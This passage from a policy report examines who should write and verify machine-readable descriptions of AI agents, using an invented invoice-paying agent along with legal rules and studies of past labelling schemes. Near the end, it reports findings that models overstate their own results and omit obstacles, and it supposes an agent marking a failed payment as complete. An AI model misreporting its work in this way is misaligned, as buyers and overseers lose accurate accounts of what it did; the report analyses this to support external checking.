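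A customer can also become the provider. Suppose the furniture maker reconfigures Larkfield's agent to screen job applicants. Under Article 25, the furniture maker would take on the provider's duties, including the documentation, because it changed the purpose in a way that made the system high-risk. Larkfield would have to help by supplying technical information unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. A plain statement of intended purpose in the record might therefore free Larkfield from that duty.

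The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required the lab to document its model and to give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Models on the market before then have until August 2027. Larkfield should be able to get documentation for the model it rents, but the Act doesn't require Larkfield to pass any of it on to the furniture maker.

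Article 99 of the Act also allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities or assessment bodies incorrect or misleading answers to their requests. An agent card on a public website isn't an answer to such a request, so the furniture maker would have to rely on its contract or on general law against misleading advertising.

### California's rule on false statements

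California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits false statements more directly, but on a very different subject. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

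The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law specifies. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year also must not misstate whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these developers. A false statement doesn't break the rule if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

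SB 53 would not apply to Larkfield, which only rents a model, or to ordinary performance claims by the lab that supplies the model. If the lab advertised 99% accuracy on scanned invoices when the true figure was 80%, the claim would be misleading, but it wouldn't concern catastrophic risk.

### Certificates for agents

Certificates are voluntary, and many describe a company more than its agent. In the 2025 Index, 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard. The common ones were SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, which mostly cover how an organisation manages security or AI.

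Buyers may learn little even when a product has been tested. Staufer and colleagues report that the firm PacketLabs ran penetration testing (a simulated attack) on HubSpot's Breeze agents. HubSpot did not publish the method or the results.

AIUC-1 is a certification standard written for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also arranges insurance for agents, sets and maintains the standard's requirements. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The reliability requirements include tests for made-up answers and unsafe tool calls, both of which would matter for an agent that enters payment details.

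The developer applies and pays for the certificate. An accredited audit firm checks the developer's policies and safeguards, and the agent goes through technical tests. The certificate lasts a year, with further tests at least every quarter. Quarterly testing fits the three-month limit in Larkfield's record quite well, although Larkfield could release several versions between tests.

An AIUC-1 certificate states that the agent met the standard's requirements. It doesn't give a success rate for a particular job, so two certified invoice agents could differ a lot in how many payments they get right. The certificate would be most useful for questions a small customer can't investigate itself, such as whether Larkfield tests for hidden instructions and has a plan for incidents. The furniture maker would still need something like Northgate's 52 invoices.

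### The invoice agent's authorship entry

Suppose the furniture maker makes publication of Northgate's result a condition of its contract, and Larkfield agrees. Larkfield also adds an entry that records who wrote and paid for each part of the record:

```json
{
  "authorship": [
    {
      "part": "Agent card; capability, reliability and risk entries",
      "writtenBy": "Larkfield",
      "paidBy": "Larkfield"
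    },
    {
      "part": "Forged-invoice test, version 2.3.0",
      "writtenBy": "Northgate",
      "paidBy": "Larkfield",
      "developerCouldRedact": true,
      "redacted": ["How the two accepted forgeries worked"],
      "developerCouldDelay": true
    },
    {
      "part": "Test of the 95% claim, version 2.3.1",
      "writtenBy": "Northgate",
      "paidBy": "customer",
      "developerCouldRedact": false,
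      "developerCouldDelay": false
    }
  ],
  "euAiAct": {
    "intendedPurpose": "Paying supplier invoices",
    "highRisk": false,
    "classifiedBy": "Larkfield"
  },
  "certificates": []
}
```

The redaction fields are based partly on terms that METR, Apollo and Transluce negotiated. Larkfield has good reason to hide how the two forgeries worked, because a fraudster could copy them. But the missing detail matters to a buyer, because Larkfield may be able to block both forgeries with one fix if they used the same trick, whereas two unrelated tricks would suggest a broader weakness. With the redaction listed, the furniture maker at least knows to ask Northgate whether the two tricks were related.

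## Should developers or independent parties write them?

Larkfield's record includes Northgate's result of 45 out of 52 because one customer made that a condition of the contract. Customers who can't set such a condition depend on whoever writes the record.

No single party should write the whole description. Only Larkfield can fill in some fields, such as which model it rents, but it also has the most to gain from exaggerating others, such as the success rate. Older labels for websites, apps, appliances and factories provide some evidence on how to divide the work. They also suggest that an outside check is worth much less if the developer chooses and pays the checker.

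### The case for developers

The developer writes the description in most current formats and, for high-risk systems, under the EU AI Act. Gebru and colleagues likewise wanted a dataset's creators to fill in its datasheet.

The main argument for having developers write the descriptions is that they know their agents best. Larkfield knows which instructions it gives the model and which invoices its agent tends to get wrong. An outsider might need to test hundreds of invoices to notice that the agent makes mistakes on second pages. But Larkfield's knowledge is mostly limited to its own code. It may not know what a third-party tool does with invoice data, and it can't know what access the furniture maker has granted.

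Developers can also update a record immediately. When Larkfield fixed its accounting tool in version 2.3.1, it could correct the record the same day, while an evaluator would first have had to hear about the change. But developers may not keep their records up to date, since the descriptions of MCP servers rarely change.

Finally, a developer is an obvious party to hold liable for false statements about its product, and there is a precedent for doing so when the statements are machine-readable. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) reports that regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a website's machine-readable privacy policy was legally binding. The US Federal Trade Commission also seemed to have the power to act against deceptive policies, but by 2010 it had never done so. Liability deters a developer only if someone is likely to enforce it, and a furniture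 maker that loses €400 to a wrong payment probably won't sue.

### The case for independent parties

Hardly anyone seems to argue that outsiders should write the whole record, but several proposals assign them the most important fields. Feng and colleagues suggest that third parties certify an agent's level of autonomy. Raskar and colleagues want an authorised issuer to sign each AgentFacts file. The AI Agent Index shows that outsiders can write whole records, at least for well-known products.

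Independent parties have less reason than developers to overstate an agent's performance. An outside tester like Northgate loses nothing if Larkfield's agent scores 87% instead of 95%, as long as Larkfield isn't its client. An independent tester can also run the same test on every invoice agent, so buyers can compare the scores.

Critics can reply that outsiders don't have enough access, and the Index's many empty safety fields support this objection. How much the lack of access matters depends on the field. Northgate can use an ordinary customer account to measure the success rate, but not to find out whether Larkfield keeps copies of the invoices.

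Larkfield also wouldn't want a competitor to learn trade secrets such as its instructions to the model or its fraud checks. A test score reveals neither, so secrecy is a weak objection to outside testing of performance. The objection is much stronger when the evidence itself is secret. For example, readers couldn't fully verify the conclusions of METR's report after Anthropic redacted parts of it.

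Outside testing also takes time. Larkfield shouldn't hold back a fix for a fault that overwrites bank details while it waits for an evaluator. It could release the fix, update the record and mark the performance fields "untested" until someone retests the agent. The record would be accurate, though it would unfairly make the improved version look worse than the old one for a few weeks.

Evaluators make mistakes too. If Northgate's answer key has the wrong amounts for three invoices, Larkfield could lose customers over failures that never happened. Making evaluators liable for such errors would encourage care, but it might also deter them from publishing unfavorable results about companies with strong legal teams. A better first step is to let the developer see and dispute the failed cases before publication, without giving it a veto.

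### Dividing the record by field

Grogan takes a third position, that different authorities should vouch for different fields according to their expertise. The deployer then adds a layer to the record with the agent's role and permissions, and users supply satisfaction ratings.

A record to which the deployer adds its own layer is clearly better than a record with one author. In Grogan's example, a financial company lets an agent write to its official reporting systems as a quarterly deadline approaches, but only for certain templates and with human review. The access ends once the report is submitted. The agent's developer couldn't have written that entry, because the company decides what access the agent has, and that access changes during the quarter.

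The weak point is keeping the verifiers honest. Grogan relies on reputation, since careful verifiers would take business from careless ones, and considers this a better safeguard than a single central verifier. That could work if buyers choose the verifiers, because buyers want accurate reports. If developers choose them, a verifier might win more business by being known as lenient.

Dividing the work can also leave gaps. A security firm might approve Larkfield's email tool and Northgate might approve its payments, while nobody checks whether a forged invoice can make the agent email out private data. At least one author has to assess the whole agent. Nobody has tested Grogan's proposal in a trial, so the best evidence on all three positions comes from other kinds of label.

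### Privacy policies written for browsers

The closest precedent for an agent record is probably the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2002. A website could send browsers a "compact policy", a string of short codes that summarised how it used cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a visitor. By default, Internet Explorer rejected cookies from third parties that sent no compact policy or declared certain unwelcome practices. Software therefore acted on websites' descriptions of themselves without a person reading them.

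Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites in August 2010. Their software checked for codes that didn't exist, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradicted each other. It found at least one such error on 11,176 sites, or 34%. That figure is a lower bound on the share of sites with faulty policies, because the software couldn't check whether a well-formed policy was true.

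Some of the policies were plainly not meant to describe anything. Amazon's was a single invented code, `AMZN`, and Facebook's in 2009 was `HONK`. Internet Explorer ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check for missing ones, so it still accepted the cookies for 98% of the faulty policies.

Many sites had copied a string that worked. Microsoft's support site recommended an incomplete policy as a way around a cookie problem, and 2,756 of the sites used it. Another 4,360 used a string from a technical blog, which had no detectable errors. But the researchers examined 30 of the sites that used the blog's string and found that half had no human-readable privacy policy. None of the policies they found properly matched the string.

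A stricter browser would have rejected `AMZN` but accepted the string from the blog. Leon and colleagues expected stricter checks to reduce the errors that software can detect, but warned that other errors might then increase.

Outside certification made no visible difference to the error rate. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, had certified 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of them (34%) had errors, the same rate as in the whole sample. Leon and colleagues inferred that TRUSTe wasn't reviewing compact policies at all. A certificate in Larkfield's record would likewise support only the fields the certifier had examined.

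The 34% figure doesn't apply to agents, because it mostly measures badly formed policies, and registries already run format checks on agent cards. The incentive does apply. Websites had a strong reason to send a policy but little reason to make it accurate, and agent developers are in a similar position, though the pressure on them is weaker so far. In March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol, no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations, so a false annotation couldn't get a tool onto a filtered list.

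That will change if orchestrators start filtering on risk fields. Larkfield discloses in its record that its agent can make an unlimited number of payments a day. An orchestrator that rejected "unlimited" but accepted a blank would repeat Internet Explorer's mistake, and developers would soon learn to leave the field blank.

### Privacy labels on apps

Apple introduced privacy labels in its app store in December 2020. Developers fill in the labels, listing what data their app collects and why. They must also list data that other companies' code collects inside the app, and keep the label up to date.

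In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the labels with what the apps did. Their system ran each app on an iPhone for three minutes, recorded the data it sent over the internet, and used a trained model to infer the purpose. Of the 5,102 apps it tested fully, 3,423 (67%) had a label that didn't match. Most of those, 3,281, sent data that the label didn't mention. The labels on 1,628 apps gave the wrong purpose.

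The 67% is too high for the app store as a whole, because the researchers concentrated on apps more likely to have problems. When they tested 400 of the apps they had left out, 9.75% had a wrong label. The rate for all apps is therefore somewhere between the two figures, before allowing for problems the system missed. Experts who manually checked 81 apps from the main sample found wrong labels on 64 (79%), so the system did miss some.

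These results weaken the argument that developers know their own systems. In games, 97% of the undeclared data went to third parties, often companies whose advertising or analytics code the developer had added to the app. Xiao and colleagues also blame vague definitions from Apple and misleading guides from the companies that supply the code. For example, 140 apps collected a user's precise location but declared only an approximate one, which an honest developer might do by mistake.

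Xiao and colleagues found 347 developers who declared that they needed data to make the app work but used it for advertising. They suggest that some of them may have meant to deceive users. The traffic can't show whether they did, but the error favours the developer.

This evidence applies to agents better than the P3P figures do, because Larkfield also builds on other companies' products. If its accounting tool sent supplier details to an analytics service, Larkfield might declare in good faith that no data leaves its systems. Clearer definitions would help with some errors, but to avoid this one Larkfield would still need to monitor the tool's traffic or get a commitment from the tool's supplier.

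An app runs on a phone that the researcher owns, so the researcher can record everything it sends. Larkfield's agent is harder to check because it runs on Larkfield's servers, and a customer sees only the payments and replies. An evaluator who wanted to repeat this study on hosted agents would need access from each developer.

### Fake products in the Energy Star programme

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. Until 2011, most manufacturers certified their own products. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four companies and sought the label for 20 products that didn't exist.

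Officials certified 15 of them, rejected two and hadn't answered about the other three when the investigation ended. They approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, as well as a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. An automated system had processed the clock's form, and officials later admitted that probably nobody had read the description.

The results depended heavily on whether officials contacted anyone else:

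| What the programme required | Products | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's word | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Verification by an outside body | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Officials rejected a ventilating fan after checking with the testing institute that GAO's fake company had named, which had never tested the fan. They rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. But they approved an air cleaner that the company's website showed as a space heater with a feather duster attached. The company had left the file number for a safety test blank, then said by e-mail that the product met the standard.

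An orchestrator should get an agent's test results from the tester. If it reads "tested by Northgate" in Larkfield's own text, it is in the same position as the officials who accepted the e-mail. A statement signed by Northgate lets the orchestrator check the claim automatically, much as the officials did when they asked about the fan.

Legal warnings didn't offer much protection. Officials told GAO that the threat of prosecution for false statements had some deterrent value, but the warning cited the wrong part of US law, and some forms had no warning.

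GAO lied on purpose, so its results show how easily a dishonest company could get the label, not how many real companies did. GAO also didn't test the controls on products already in shops, which included the tests competitors sometimes ran on each other's products. Complaints from competitors had led to an agreement with LG over how to test some of its refrigerators. A rival could similarly hire Larkfield's agent and publish its errors. The rival would have an incentive to pick difficult invoices, so it should publish the invoices too.

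Since January 2011, Energy Star has required outside certification before a product gets the label. Certification bodies also test products from shops. Energy Star reports that in 2023 they tested more than 1,200 and disqualified 74, a compliance rate of 94%. Certified products therefore still need later testing. There is no matching figure from before the change, so we can't tell how much outside certification helped.

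When testers buy a product from a shop, the manufacturer can't send them a specially tuned one. The equivalent for a hosted agent is testing it through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer. Unlike a refrigerator, however, Larkfield's agent may change after the test, so agents would need testing more often.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire outside environmental auditors since 1996. On paper, the auditors faced strict rules. They had to renew their certification every two years and couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The state could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

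But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it would usually cost to take all the required measurements, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They covered 473 plants in two regions over two years and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

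- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

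The researchers then compared auditors' readings with repeat measurements in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard in 29% of cases. Under the new ones, they were 80% less likely to do so, a fall of 23 percentage points. The plants also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firms reported more truthfully when the plant couldn't choose them. So the new rules probably didn't just attract more honest auditors.

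This is the best of the four studies for deciding who should write the descriptions, because it is a randomised trial that compares two ways of organising outside checks. It counts against Grogan's reliance on reputation. Before the trial, auditors competed for business, and Duflo and colleagues explain why leniency would have helped them win it. Northgate's test of forged invoices, which Larkfield paid for, deserves more suspicion than its later test for the furniture maker.

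The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without repeat measurements would leave auditors free to take bribes, and repeat measurements alone would be weak if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped on its own.

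A developer can pay for a test without controlling it, as long as someone else picks the tester and the price doesn't depend on the result. For pollution audits, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, and plants there pay a fixed cost for the audit, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial.

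The 80% figure is unlikely to hold exactly for AI agents. A pollution reading has a standard method and a legal limit, while two competent evaluators could reasonably disagree about which invoices to test an agent on. But agents may be easier to recheck, since repeating a test on a second set of invoices costs less than sending engineers to a factory.

The bigger difference is that Gujarat had a regulator that could close a plant for not submitting an audit. Even so, about three in ten plants in the trial submitted none in a given year, though some of these had closed or claimed that the rule didn't apply to them. Nobody can require Larkfield to accept a randomly chosen evaluator. A large registry or a company that sells orchestrators could refuse to list agents whose developers don't accept one, but it might lose developers to a less demanding competitor.

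### The cost of checking many small agents

Fully testing every agent would take a lot of work. The official MCP registry alone had 24,135 servers in August. At half a day each, testing one version of every server would take one person about 12,000 working days, or 55 years. Testers could skip most of the servers, since many don't work or have few users, but any agent they test could have a new version a week later that needs testing too.

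High fixed costs also favour large companies. If an outside test cost €5,000 and Larkfield needed four a year, it would pay €20,000, or €500 for each of its 40 customers. A competitor with 4,000 customers would pay €5 per customer for the same tests, and might support making them compulsory.

Small manufacturers had this worry about Energy Star. For *Energy Star* (2011), GAO interviewed 23 manufacturers soon after outside certification began. Almost all said participation had become more expensive, and a few expected larger businesses to dominate as a result. But almost all also planned to stay, although some might submit fewer products. These were early opinions from a sample too small to generalise from, so they don't show that competition fell.

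Random checks would cost much less than testing everyone. Suppose an evaluator tests one developer in five each year, and exaggerating its success rate would earn Larkfield an extra €20,000. The earlier test with 52 invoices catches an agent that claims 95% but achieves 85% about four times in five. Larkfield's chance of getting caught in a year is therefore:

```
0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16
```

To make exaggeration unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed €20,000 / 0.16, or €125,000. A penalty that large could bankrupt a small company. The same test also wrongly rejects an accurate claim up to 5% of the time, and an honest developer would have up to a 1% chance each year of an undeserved penalty.

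Requiring a second failed test, with new invoices, would reduce that chance to about 0.05%, but more dishonest developers would escape, so the penalty would need to rise to about €156,000. Removal from a registry might be more practical than a fine, because it needs no court and costs a dishonest developer more as its sales grow.

Either penalty should come with a fair appeal. GAO recommended that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which leads Energy Star, consider an independent review of its decisions to disqualify products, but the agency neither agreed nor disagreed. According to ENERGY STAR, manufacturers can now dispute a failed test before their product is disqualified, but they send the dispute to the EPA itself. Larkfield would want someone other than Northgate to decide whether Northgate's answer key was wrong.

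### Deployers, registries and users

Deployers should write the fields about their own deployment. The furniture maker knows which accounts its agent can reach, who approves payments and how much money is at stake. It has less reason than Larkfield to describe the agent too favorably, but an employee who granted too much access may prefer not to record it. Exporting the permissions automatically, as Elsayed and Jones suggest, would help. Most of these fields should stay private because they would help a thief.

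Registries are better placed to check records than to write them. They see many agents at once, so they can spot copied text or an implausible score. The system that Xiao and colleagues built took about three minutes per app, which is fast enough for a large app store. A registry could run a similar check on any tool whose code it can execute, which excludes Larkfield's hosted agent.

A registry also has to be careful about what a listing implies, because a buyer could easily mistake it for approval even if the registry had checked only the file's format. Real businesses asked to buy products from two of GAO's fake companies because those companies were listed as Energy Star partners. Registries that compete for listings may also hesitate to reject popular agents.

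Users know things nobody else does, such as whether a supplier received the right amount. But their ratings are easy to fake, as the blockchain registries showed, and a customer in a dispute over a refund has a reason to exaggerate. Counts of payments and errors from identified customers would be more useful than star ratings, and someone other than Larkfield should collect them.

### The agent as author

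An agent could also write its own record, but current evidence suggests that models don't yet report on their own work reliably enough. The advantages would be that the agent is present for every task, never forgets to update a file, and would cost almost nothing.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that models' write-ups of their own research overstated the results.

Omissions may be harder to notice than exaggerations. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two tests its newest models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work.

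Neither finding is about an agent writing a record for buyers, but the invoice agent could make similar mistakes. If it couldn't open an invoice's second page, it might pay the total on the first page and report the job as complete. If the agent compiled the record from its own reports, that job would count as a success.

Clearer instructions might help, but Larkfield writes its agent's instructions, so the agent's account of itself isn't independent of its developer. Larkfield could ask it for a more candid summary or a more flattering one.

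Ordinary software can avoid much of this by recording events as they happen. A log of tool calls can show how many payments the agent attempted, and the bank's statement can show how many went through. The agent could then draft an explanation of the failures for a person to check against the log, but it shouldn't decide which runs count as failures.

### Who could write and check each field

The table applies this evidence to Larkfield's agent. The division of fields is an inference from the studies above and from how the invented agent works. No study has tested it.

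Generally, whoever knows a fact first-hand should record it. If that party also gains by misstating it, readers should look for confirmation from someone that party didn't choose. The tester should write and sign the entry for measured performance, so that Larkfield can't report 87% as 95%. The hardest field is the one that states where the invoice data goes, because the companies that know have a reason to hide it and a customer can't see it from outside.

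| Field | Who can know it | Who gains by misstating it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, provider and address | Larkfield | An impostor | The client or registry, from the domain and signature |
| Model and software version | Larkfield; the lab, for the model | Larkfield, if it switches to a cheaper model | An auditor with access to Larkfield's servers |
| Skills and accepted files | Larkfield | Larkfield, by appearing in more searches | Any client, with a few trial invoices |
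| Success rate | Anyone who tests enough invoices | Larkfield, if too high; a competitor, if too low | An evaluator whom Larkfield didn't choose, with unseen invoices |
| Repeated success and response to timeouts | Anyone with a practice bank account and enough runs | Larkfield | The same evaluator |
| Largest payment and allowed payees | Larkfield | Larkfield, by understating them | The furniture maker, in a practice account; its bank can enforce a limit |
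| Where invoice data goes | Larkfield, in part; its tools' suppliers | Larkfield and those suppliers | An auditor who can see the traffic on Larkfield's servers |
| Known failures | Larkfield and past customers | Larkfield, by leaving them out | An evaluator, or customers who pool their errors |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Whoever runs the attacks | Larkfield | A security firm, with new attacks each time |
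| Access granted | The furniture maker | The employee who granted too much | Its security team, from exported permissions |
| Approval points | Larkfield, for the defaults; the furniture maker, for its own settings | Larkfield, by making the agent look safer | The furniture maker, with invoices that should trigger approval |
| Wrong payments in real use | The furniture maker, its bank and its suppliers | Larkfield, by hiding them; a customer who wants a refund, by exaggerating | An auditor who compares bank statements with invoices |
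| Incident contact | Larkfield | Hardly anyone | Anyone, with a test message |
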